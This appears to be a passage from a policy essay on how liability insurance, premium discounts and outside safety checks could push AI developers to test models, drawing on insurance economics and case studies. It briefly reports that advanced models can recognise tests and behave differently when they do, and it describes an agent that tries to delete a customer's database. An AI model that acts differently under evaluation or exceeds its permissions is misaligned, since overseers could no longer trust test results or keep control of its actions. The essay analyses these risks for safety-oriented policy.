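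Trout recommends basing the fee on the computation used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Such a fee might discourage very large training runs, but two developers with the same adjusted amount would pay the same even if only one tested thoroughly. The fee would give developers a reason to test only if the survey covered their precautions.

### Strict liability and its cost to victims

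The example so far has assumed strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the small developer could avoid all damages by testing. It would test, because the test costs $2m and it expects to lose $2.4m if it is negligent. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives judgment-proof parties a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking care frees them from liability. In the example, a developer needs $25m of assets for testing to be worthwhile under negligence, compared with $50m under strict liability.

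But the rule works only if a court can tell whether the developer tested properly. If victims can never prove that it didn't, the developer owes nothing and has no legal reason to test.

Many tort scholars expect such proof to be difficult because AI decisions are opaque, so they favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that these scholars overlook the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the developer's insurer must also cover the same injuries, the public pays for two sets of insurance, partly through higher prices for AI products.

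In the example, moving from an unworkable negligence rule to strict liability with verified testing saves society $2m. If the duplicated insurance cost more than that, people would be worse off despite having fewer accidents. Parra and Winter give this concern some support by suggesting that victims can insure themselves more reliably than companies can obtain liability cover, which favours a negligence rule.

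Geistfeld's argument is strongest for injuries to a developer's own customers, who pay its prices and may have good health insurance. It is weaker when an AI agent breaks into the computers of a business that never bought the product, and when the harm is catastrophic. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. There would be little cover to duplicate, and a judgment-proof developer would leave much of the loss with the victims.

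### Can the largest developers pay?

In 2025, Trout asked which frontier developers could survive a $20bn liability, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, but Anthropic and OpenAI might not. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2bn and OpenAI's valuation at $300bn.

Both companies were growing fast, and OpenAI projected that its revenue would more than triple that year, to $13bn. Trout thought either might cover a $20bn liability by raising more money from investors. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which could give it another way to cover such a liability.

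However, investors might refuse to provide money after a catastrophe. A company can have high revenue without enough profit to pay claims, and its valuation depends on investors' confidence, which a serious accident could destroy just as the claims arrived. Much of the companies' value also lies in algorithms, brands and staff, which victims can't easily turn into cash.

The worst losses under discussion are larger still. For comparison, Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10bn, which a large developer might be able to pay, and the US cost of the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion, which no company could pay.

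Suppose a developer could raise $100bn, and a precaution would cut its chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. These figures, like those in the worked example, are invented. The precaution is worth $1bn to society, but the developer would spend at most $100m on it. Adding $20bn of compulsory cover, with a premium that fully reflected the precaution, would increase that to $120m, still far less than the precaution is worth to society.

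This supports Trout's 2025 conclusion, which surprised him, that judgment-proofness is not the main reason to want insurance for the largest developers. He gives more weight to their race for market share, their overconfidence, and each developer's preference for leaving safety research to the others.

The effect is smaller still at the limits insurers will offer, which Trout puts at a few hundred million dollars. Compulsory cover of $500m would make the precaution worth only $500,000 more to the large developer. A law requiring $20bn of cover might stop the developer from operating, because no insurer would sell the policy.

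Parra and Winter warn that even in established markets, liability cover for large risks sometimes becomes very expensive or unavailable. Compulsory cover is therefore better suited to smaller developers, because a $100m policy can pay for most of the harm they are likely to cause. Smaller developers are also the most likely to go bankrupt after an accident.

### Why companies buy cover at all

A widely owned company has little reason to behave like a risk-averse person. Its shareholders can own shares in many companies, so an accident at one company needn't cost them much. Economists have long been puzzled that such companies buy insurance against fires and lawsuits.

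Parra and Winter conjecture that firms buy insurance to get help with managing risk. A fire insurer invests in learning how to assess and prevent fires across many businesses, and it would be wasteful for every customer to develop the same expertise. This explanation fits frontier AI less well for now, because a developer usually knows much more about its models than any insurer does.

The help may also do little for safety. Trout writes that cyber insurers sometimes provide lawyers who prevent outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company may then pay less in damages, but it also learns less about preventing the next attack. An AI developer could buy the same service after an accident.

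A developer also has a reason to insure if its customers insist on proof of cover. In the example, the small developer would buy full cover if the cover brought in more than $3.6m of extra profit. It would then also run the test, provided the insurer could verify that it had done so, and no law would be needed.

Customers, however, mainly want protection against their own losses. Shavell argues that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a company's victims are its customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay more for a safer product. A hospital that never bought the developer's AI agent has no such influence and can't insist that the developer carry insurance before the agent breaks into the hospital's computers. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest for harm to people who aren't customers.

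## Premium discounts and policy conditions tied to safety tests

Compulsory cover makes a small developer safer only if its insurer can tell, at least some of the time, whether it tested. The evidence need not be conclusive. Suppose an outside laboratory spends a week searching each new model for serious failures that the developer's own report missed, and passes the model if it finds none. This check will occasionally fail a careful developer and sometimes pass a careless one, but the insurer can still offer a discount for a pass or make a pass a condition of cover. It can also refuse to pay a claim if it learns that the developer skipped its tests.

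### What a check adds to the loss record

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when evidence of this kind belongs in a contract. In his model, both sides see the loss *x* and a second signal *y*, such as the result of a check, but only the insured knows its own effort *a*. Let *f* be the probability of a particular loss and signal occurring together. The signal adds nothing if this probability splits into two factors,

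*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*).

Effort then affects only the factor that doesn't contain the signal, so someone who knows the loss learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Otherwise the signal is *informative*, and Holmstrom proves that some contract using it makes both sides better off than the best contract based on losses alone.

Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* credits it to Holmstrom (1979) and Shavell (1979), and reports that economists regard it as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard.

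In the worked example, suppose a developer that tested thoroughly passes the outside check 90% of the time, and one that did not passes 30% of the time. Suppose also that, among developers that took the same care, those that pass are no less likely to have an accident. The insurer could then see four things:

| What the insurer sees | Chance if the developer tested | Chance if it did not | Likelihood without testing, relative to with |
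|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no accident | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0.3 times |
| Pass, accident | 3.6% | 2.4% | 0.7 times |
| Fail, no accident | 9.6% | 64.4% | 6.7 times |
| Fail, accident | 0.4% | 5.6% | 14 times |

Ignoring the check result, an accident is twice as likely if the developer skipped the test, while a failed check is seven times as likely. Passing the check and then having an accident is still more likely for a developer that tested. In Holmstrom's best contract, the size of a penalty or bonus depends on how strongly the evidence indicates low or high effort, so most of the penalty should follow a failed check rather than an accident.

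Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If both sides can find out which part failed, the contract should pay him more when the fault was not his. An investigation after an AI accident could similarly show whether the cause was a weakness that testing should have found or a change the customer made later.

Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, because a small discount based on it adds almost no risk. Holmstrom points out that his result doesn't show how large that value is, so an expensive check may not be worth buying.

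For some developers, a safety check is never worthwhile. According to Harris and Raviv (1979), an insurer gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral party, because a deductible alone solves the problem, as it did in the worked example. A check helps with developers that dislike risk and those with less than $50m to lose.

### A $3.3m discount instead of a $50m deductible

Suppose the developer has full cover and gets a discount *d* if it passes. Write *q₁* and *q₀* for its chance of passing with and without thorough testing. Testing is worth its cost *c* when

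*c* ≤ (*q₁* − *q₀*) × *d*.

The discount must therefore be at least $2m / 0.6, or about $3.3m. The incentive gap was $50m when only accidents counted, because testing changes the chance of an accident by just four percentage points. Testing changes the chance of passing by 60 points, so a fifteenth as much money is enough.

The insurer can charge $7m and refund $3.3m if the developer passes the test. A developer that tests pays $4m on average, which is the fair premium, and its total cost is $6m. The small developer's $30m of assets could not cover a $50m loss, but they are enough for it to bear the loss of the $3.3m refund.

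With the best deductible, the risk-averse developer's total cost was $6.4m. With the discount, the developer faces only a 10% chance of losing $3.3m through bad luck, and bearing that risk costs it about $5,000. The developer would gain from the check if the laboratory charged less than about $370,000.

The insurer can also combine the discount with a deductible *R*. The developer then runs the safety tests when 0.6*d* + 0.04*R* is at least $2m, so a $20m deductible lowers the necessary discount to $2m.

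The insurer has to promise the discount before the check. If it waited for the result and then charged each developer for its estimated risk, the discount would be too small. If half of all developers tested, the insurer would estimate average losses of $5m for a developer that passed and $7.5m for one that failed, a difference of only $2.5m. This difference never exceeds about $2.6m, whatever proportion of developers test.

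Competition can undermine the discount, just as it can undermine a surcharge, because a rival insurer may attribute a failed check to bad luck and offer the developer a policy for $4m. The insurer could prevent this by collecting the full $7m at the start and refunding the discount later.

Holmstrom notes that the insurer can save money by checking policies at random. If it checked one policy in four, a failure would have to cost the developer about $13.3m. That is still far less than $50m, but it would be a heavy charge for a careful developer that failed by chance.

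### When the developer prepares for the check

So far, a careless developer could pass the test only by luck. Suppose it can instead spend $0.5m tuning its model to the laboratory's known methods, for example by training the model to refuse attacks the laboratory has used before. The tuning raises the developer's chance of passing to 80% but leaves the chance of an accident at 8%.

With a $3.3m discount, tuning is the cheapest choice. It costs the developer $4.8m in all, including the premium, compared with $6m for real testing. The insurer collects $4.3m on average and pays out $8m. To make testing worthwhile, the discount must now satisfy

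(0.9 − 0.8) × *d* ≥ $2m − $0.5m,

which requires $15m. The insurer would have to charge $17.5m and return $15m after a pass. A developer that had done everything right would still have a 10% chance of paying $17.5m, more than twice the fair premium for an untested model. If tuning raised the chance of passing to 90%, no discount would work, because the careless developer would pass as often as the careful one and spend less.

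A deductible can help here, since tuning a model to the check doesn't prevent accidents. Even if tuned models pass 90% of the time, a $37.5m deductible combined with a discount of about $0.8m makes the developer test. A deductible alone would have to be $50m. The check still helps because faking care now costs $0.5m, so real testing costs only $1.5m more.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a more general form of this problem in 1991. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so the best contract sometimes gives a weak reward or none. Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes the move from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to ones in which employees have many tasks and firms also use non-financial instruments.

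AI developers do some safety work for reasons unrelated to insurance, such as their reputation or their staff's concern. Suppose a developer splits a $2m safety budget evenly between dangers that the laboratory tests for and dangers that it doesn't, which reduces accident risk by two percentage points in each group. To win the discount, the developer moves the whole budget to the tested dangers, which reduces the risk from those by three points and the risk from the untested ones by none. The developer passes more often, but its chance of an accident rises from 4% to 5%.

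An AI model can also distort a safety test's result even if its developer is honest. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that advanced models can sometimes recognise a test, and that some behave differently when they do. If this alone raised an untested model's chance of passing to 80%, the developer wouldn't have to pay for tuning, and the discount would have to be $20m. An insurer would therefore want tests that closely resemble ordinary use, and evidence of how the model behaves after release.

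### Discounts, conditions and refused claims

If the insurer ties only a discount to the safety test, a developer that fails still has cover. The insurer could instead refuse to sell a policy until the developer passes. Trout includes such conditions among insurers' tools against moral hazard, along with refusing claims when the insured has violated the policy's terms.

| Term | Consequence for the developer | When testing pays | Who pays the victims |
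|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for a pass | Pays more if it fails | The discount is at least $3.3m | The insurer |
| Pass as a condition of cover | Gets no policy if it fails | Having the policy is worth at least $3.3m to the developer | The developer, as far as it can |
| Refusal after a breach | Bears the loss if the insurer proves the breach | The insurer can prove a breach in at least 25% of losses | The developer, as far as it can |

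Requiring a developer to pass a safety test to get cover works like a premium discount whose size depends on how much the developer needs insurance. If its customers insist on proof of cover, the developer will work hard to pass. If it has little use for the policy, it can release the model uninsured after failing, unless the law forbids that.

Refusing a claim works differently because the insurer can do it only after a loss. Suppose the developer has full cover and promises to test thoroughly. If it skips the test, it has an 8% chance of a $100m loss. Let *b* be the insurer's chance of proving the breach. A developer that skips the test then expects to lose 8% × *b* × $100m, or $8m × *b*, which exceeds the $2m cost of the test if *b* is more than 25%.

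Mistakes raise that threshold. If the insurer also wrongly refused one in ten claims from developers that had tested, it would have to prove 30% of real breaches. The threshold is higher still, at about 83%, for the developer with only $30m to lose. If the insurer refused that developer's claim, the victims would receive $30m and go without the other $70m.

In one of Shavell's two cases, the insurer can observe care, either before or after a loss. Investigating after a loss is cheaper. If it costs $1m to establish how well a developer tested, an insurer that investigates before every release spends $1m per release. One that investigates only after accidents spends an average of $40,000 per release, if developers test and 4% of releases cause an accident. Holmstrom's principle also applies here, since a signal can be informative even if the insurer collects it only after a bad outcome.

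An investigation after an accident comes too late to change the premium or stop the release. Investigators also have to reconstruct what the developer did months earlier, mostly from the developer's own records. An insurer can avoid paying a $100m claim by showing that the developer breached a policy condition, so developers may not trust its findings. A promise to run a named test is easier to enforce than a promise to test "thoroughly", but the developer can tune its model to that test.

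Refusing to pay also requires an insurer willing to leave victims unpaid. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), a study of leaking fuel tanks, describes US state funds that could limit payment when an owner had broken the technical rules. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the researchers that the funds did not always use this power. Owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have delayed the clean-up the funds existed to pay for. An insurer that refused to pay for a large AI accident would probably face similar pressure. A policy could avoid the conflict by requiring the insurer to pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer, but this would deter only a developer with enough money to repay.

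### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Yin and colleagues' study is the best evidence that premiums tied to visible precautions can prevent accidents. Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which corrode and leak into the groundwater. Federal rules of 1988 required owners to have at least $1m of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover, financed mainly by fuel taxes. Owners typically paid the funds $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusting.

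By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, with premiums that depended on the tank. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Choosing double walls cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra, but the premium savings over 30 years were worth more than $5,300 at the time of purchase. The discount therefore met the condition that it exceed the cost of the precaution.

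Yin and colleagues compared leaks before and after the change:

| Leaks per 100 sites a year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were tightening. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. This meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in clean-up costs.

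Adverse selection can't easily explain the result, because owners did not choose between the two systems. Almost all of them used the subsidised state fund where there was one, and nobody could use it after it closed. The share of petrol station sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan between 1990 and 2003, compared with 57 in Illinois, so the result doesn't simply reflect more closures in Michigan. Among the sites that stayed open, leaks fell from 8.8 to 5.8 per 100 in Michigan and from 5.7 to 4.5 in Illinois. Some of that improvement may have come from closing the most leak-prone sites rather than from better maintenance, but both are precautions. Withdrawing a risky model would be the equivalent of such a closure for an AI developer.

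Michigan was the only state in the study that changed its system, and the reported margins of error account for misrecorded leaks but not for other events that might have affected Michigan alone. Michigan also started with the most leaks, so it had more room to improve. Private insurance brought deductibles and surcharges for past leaks as well as discounts, so the study measures their combined effect.

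An insurer can also judge a tank far more easily than an AI model. The number of walls is visible, it stays the same for decades, and engineers know how it affects leaks. An owner can't make a single-walled tank look double-walled for an inspection. The study therefore gives more support to discounts for precautions that most resemble tank walls in these ways, such as secure storage of the model or a tested procedure for withdrawing it, than to discounts for good test scores.

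In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find that insurance can lead firms to take efficient precautions even when fines and rules don't. In their study, small tank owners could escape fines through bankruptcy, and firms ignored rules requiring them to manage their risks.

### Drivers who agree to be watched

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one such US programme using an insurer's records matched with its competitors' prices. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the programme was the country's first major one of this kind, and the data covered more than a million drivers.

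Monitored drivers had fewer accidents partly because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, which is selection. The volunteers also became 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them, which is a reduction in moral hazard.

An insurer that compared volunteers with everyone else would overestimate the effect of monitoring if safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. Suppose drivers who refuse monitoring have ten accidents per thousand, and volunteers would have had eight without it. If monitoring makes volunteers 30% safer, they have 5.6, and the insurer would credit monitoring with a 44% reduction. The error could be worse among AI developers. Suppose only those that already tested thoroughly accepted an outside check, and they had half as many accidents as the rest. The insurer would credit the check with halving accidents even if it had prevented none.

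The 30% improvement applies to the monitored period. An AI developer might likewise take the most care with the releases that the laboratory examines, which is a reason for the insurer to require checks throughout the policy year rather than a single inspection before it sells the policy.

Many drivers were reluctant to be monitored, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. An AI developer has more to hide, and if it valued its secrecy at $1m, the insurer would have to compensate it for that loss as well as for the test. Jin and Vasserman also estimate that letting drivers take their data to other insurers would reduce monitoring, because the first insurer would gain less from collecting it. An insurer that paid for an expensive AI evaluation would have the same reason to keep the results from its rivals.

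### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from events such as hacking and data theft, and it resembles AI insurance more closely than fuel tank or car insurance does. Its early supporters expected it to improve security. In *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan traced the market from the late 1990s to 2005 and predicted that discounts would lead firms to protect themselves better. Some early policies also had conditions, such as a $10m policy offered by Cigna, Cisco and NetSolve in 1998 that required the customer to buy a security assessment and monitoring as well.

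Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance failed to improve customers' security as hoped. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires about practices such as encryption, and sometimes required specific security controls. But a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and leave it switched off on some old accounts. Because insurers struggled to assess security, most set premiums mainly by a customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little or nothing on its premium.

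In the worked example, a questionnaire would be a check that nearly everyone passes. If careful developers passed 90% of the time and careless ones 85%, the discount would have to be $40m, which is not much better than waiting for accidents.

Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers became good at reducing what their customers owed after an incident, and that some avoided collecting detailed reports for fear that people suing the customer would obtain them. They expect AI insurance to develop in the same way, since AI changes quickly and insurers lack the expertise to judge it. They prefer laws that require audits, tests and incident reports.

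Trout accepts some of this criticism but thinks cyber insurers have begun to solve the problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that control standard. But companies had other reasons to adopt it, and neither source offers a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

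Trout also replies that even crude premiums discourage excessive risk, because a developer that deploys more AI pays more. Such premiums give the developer a reason to release fewer models, but not to test each one better.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated, and point out that cyber insurance has grown into a $16.6bn market in the United States. That growth shows that insurers can sell cover for a new and changing risk, but not that their customers became safer, since an insurer can make good profits on customers whose security never improves. CSIS observes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security controls.

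AI insurers have the advantage of being able to test the product itself. Trout notes that red-teaming a live AI system is cheap compared with stress-testing a nuclear plant. A laboratory can attack a model thousands of times before anyone buys a policy, so the insurer doesn't have to rely only on the customer's answers to a questionnaire.

### What AI insurers look for in 2026

The new specialist insurers say they use this advantage. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published by the AI insurer Armilla, argue for basing insurance decisions on a customer's governance, outside assurance and evaluation results. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written by staff of an AI insurer, describes insurers as enforcing standards and running audits that determine the price. Both pieces promote a service their authors' employers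 sell.

The most detailed plan is Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision, and recommends that insurers

- ask which standards an outside auditor has checked the customer against, and use the audit report;
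- run or require performance evaluations, red-teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing, which means deliberately causing faults to see how a system copes;
- use the evaluation scores in setting the premium, and adjust it for the safeguards in place;
- repeat the tests during the policy and help the customer fix what they reveal.

These are proposals, and few current policies work this way. Most AI agent risk still falls under "silent" policies, where no test affects the premium. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

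The plan also works better for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. Under the plan, insurers would work with the providers of frontier models to monitor a customer's controls. OpenAI can supply fairly independent evidence about a hospital that uses its model, but if OpenAI is the customer, the insurer would be relying on the company it was trying to check.

### Who chooses the checker

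New laws could give insurers better evidence, depending on who controls the audit. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) examines proposals for governments to license private verification organisations that would certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit how they manage risk and to report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five of these organisations.

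Under these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its auditor. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. In the worked example, a developer could look for a laboratory that passes 90% of untested models, and no discount based on that laboratory's verdict would make testing worthwhile.

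Weil would have the insurer choose the auditor, because the insurer loses money if the audit is wrong. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. This is a better arrangement, though an insurer may still be tempted to be lenient with a customer it wants to keep. If it insures an untested model for a $4m premium, it loses $4m on average, but in 92 years out of 100 there is no accident and the policy looks profitable. Weil also concedes that an insurer has little reason to assess catastrophes accurately if they would bankrupt it. He would make insurers publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

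Disclosure laws help insurers in a different way. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law caps financial penalties at $1m, half the cost of the test in the worked example. But a developer's public statement of its safeguards gives an insurer specific terms to write into the policy, and the law also protects whistleblowers. If their evidence raised the insurer's chance of proving a skipped test from 15% to 25%, the threat of refusing the claim would be enough to make the developer test.

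Some proposals go further and protect a certified developer from lawsuits. Weil warns that this replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to earn the certificate. Suppose the developer in the worked example has no insurance, can pay the full $100m, and would owe nothing after an accident if its model had passed the check. Real testing would cost it $2.4m on average, including the damages it would still owe if the model failed the check. Tuning the model to the check would cost it $2.1m. The developer would have done real testing without the legal protection, but with it the developer tunes the model instead, which raises the chance of an accident from 4% to 8%.

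## Setting a premium with few losses and a changing model

An insurer that wants to reward testing has to estimate the chance that the developer causes a loss, which sets the premium, and how much testing lowers that chance, which sets the discount. In the worked example, the chance was 8% without thorough testing and 4% with it. A real insurer has to find these figures itself, and it may learn the chance of a loss fairly well while knowing almost nothing about the effect of testing.

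Suppose the insurer can confirm that the developer ran the test, but thinks it could remove between one and six percentage points of risk. The fair discount on $100m of full cover is then between $1m and $6m. If the discount is too large, the insurer loses money on every tested model, so a cautious insurer offers $1m. The test costs $2m, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the test would have removed four points, it would have cut expected losses by $4m, and skipping it wastes $2m on each release.

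The insurer doesn't need the exact figure. A discount just above $2m is enough to make the developer test, and the insurer gains from offering it if testing removes more than about two points. But the insurer still needs some evidence to be confident that testing removes that much.

### How slowly a loss record builds up

Suppose the insurer watches a series of tested releases and asks whether their accident rate is really below 8%. It wants at most a 5% chance of crediting a useless test, and an 80% chance of recognising a test that cuts the risk to 4%. By the usual approximation, the number of independent releases it needs is

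*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.08 − 0.04)]²,

or about 230. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Over 230 releases, the insurer would expect about 18 accidents if the test did nothing and nine if it worked.

This assumes the insurer already knows the 8% figure for untested models. If it also had to learn that figure, by comparing tested and untested releases, it would need about 435 of each.

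The insurer can draw conclusions sooner from a record with no losses. After 36 releases without a loss, it can rule out an 8% risk per release at the same 5% level, because 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. But a developer whose true risk is 4% has only a 23% chance of completing 36 releases without a loss. To rule out a 0.2% risk of catastrophe per release, the insurer would need about 1,500 releases without one.

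Even a developer that releases models quickly would take years to produce that many. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. At one release every three weeks, 36 releases take about two years and 230 take thirteen. An insurer that covered five such developers could collect 230 in under three years, but only by treating all five as equally risky.

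Successive releases also tend to share training methods and safeguards, so they are not independent. If they came in families of five, with a correlation of 0.25 between the results within a family, the insurer would need twice as many releases as it would if they were independent. The oldest releases also soon become poor evidence about the newest. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, which is a 64-fold increase over two years.

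### How much weight a short record deserves

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a short record with a prior estimate. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann developed it in the 1960s. The insurer estimates a developer's risk as

*Z* × (the developer's own loss rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the prior estimate), with *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

*Z* is the *credibility weight*, the share of the estimate that rests on the developer's own record, and *n* is the number of releases in that record. The constant *k* is the number of releases at which the record and the prior estimate get equal weight. It equals the variance in one developer's results due to luck, divided by the variance in true risk between developers. If developers have similar true risks, *k* is large and a developer's own record gets little weight.

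Suppose the prior estimate is 6% and true risks typically differ from it by about 3.3 percentage points. Then *k* is 50, and after ten releases the developer's own record gets a weight of 10/60, or 17%. The fair premium on $100m of cover would start at $6m. It would fall to $5m after ten releases without a loss, or rise to about $6.7m if there were one accident among the ten.

That calculation counts an old release as heavily as a new one. If each new release halves the relevance of all earlier ones, the record never counts for more than two releases (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Its weight never exceeds 2/52, just under 4%, however long the developer stays in business. A perfect record would save the developer at most about $230,000 per release. An accident on the latest release would add about $1.9m to the next premium, and the addition would halve with every release after that. In total, the accident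 would raise the developer's premiums by less than $4m, well below the $50m gap needed to make the test worthwhile.

Insurers can only guess the value of *k* until they know how much developers differ. If *k* is 20, the weight on the developer's own losses could reach 9%, but more than 90% of the weight would still be on the prior estimate. The insurer therefore needs a good prior estimate based on something other than those losses.

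### How insurers priced other rare disasters

Insurers have sold cover for rare disasters before. Trout compares several cases using *loss ratios*, which express claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, to leave room for expenses, capital and profit.

| Risk | How insurers priced it beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism in the United States | They included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge | After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many excluded it, and the price of a dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold |
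| Pandemics, life insurance | They modelled extra deaths from past epidemics and held capital against them | Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well |
| Pandemics, business interruption | They did not foresee long lockdowns, and many believed their wording excluded pandemics | They took heavy losses, and courts ruled against some of the wording |
| Catastrophic cyberattacks | They used scenarios and past losses, with strict limits and exclusions | NotPetya cost insurers about $3bn in 2017, but the US cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4% |

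Trout concludes that insurers price recognised dangers competently, even when they are very unsure how likely those dangers are, but fail badly with dangers they haven't thought of. US insurers did not charge for terrorism risk before 2001, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Covid-19 hurt cyber insurers too, because criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

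The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how cases are classified in hindsight. Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout counts as a failure to foresee the pandemic. It could also be called a failure to price cyberattacks. Policy limits and exclusions also protected cyber insurers from their errors, so good loss ratios don't show that they had estimated the worst losses correctly.

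A loss ratio also concerns only the overall level of risk. Trout acknowledges that the cyber figures show little about whether insurers can tell safer customers from riskier ones, as they must to offer a testing discount. Trout and colleagues offer some evidence that insurers can. In 2020, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to better selection and control of customers. But ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap between the top and bottom quarters, even if luck is the only difference.

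The nuclear industry provides better evidence on both estimates. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Part of the gap may arise because premiums also cover expenses and the cost of holding capital, which makes insurers look more pessimistic than they are. On differences between plants, the insurers' engineering ratings agree with regulators' reports and the industry's own safety index. This agreement shows that several groups of inspectors notice the same faults, but it doesn't show that the ratings predict accidents.

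Trout expects premiums for frontier AI to be 6% to 10% of the policy limit. If claims take 40% to 60% of those premiums, insurers will pay out between 2.4% and 6% of the limit in an average year. The 4% invented for the worked example falls within this range. An insurer can't tell from these premiums how much less it would pay out for a developer that tests.

The loss ratio will not help much in checking such prices either, because a single policy will have no claims in most years whether or not its price is right.

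### Near misses

Accidents are rare, but *near misses*, events that could have caused a loss and didn't, may be common. An example is an agent that tries to delete a customer's database and is stopped only by a missing permission. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every $100m accident. A developer with a 4% chance of an accident per release then averages 0.8 near misses per release, and one with an 8% chance averages 1.6. By counting near misses, the insurer could tell the two developers apart after about 13 releases, instead of the 230 it would need if it counted only accidents.

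To use this method, the insurer needs to know how many near misses occur and how much customers use the model. It can then calculate the rate of near misses per use and apply the ratio of one in 20 to get the chance of an accident. It can check the method by seeing whether models with more near misses later have more accidents.

The ratio of accidents to near misses is the weak point. The insurer would need around 25 accidents to estimate it to within about 20%, and it has had too few. Testing could also change the ratio. If a developer trains its model out of the clumsy mistakes that cause most near misses, but not out of the rare skilful ones, near misses will fall without any fall in accidents.

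The counts may be unreliable too. Trout and colleagues doubt that persuasion can get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, so they want governments to require reports of severe incidents. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Even an honest developer can miss failures, because an agent may seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. A low count could therefore mean a safe model or poor monitoring.

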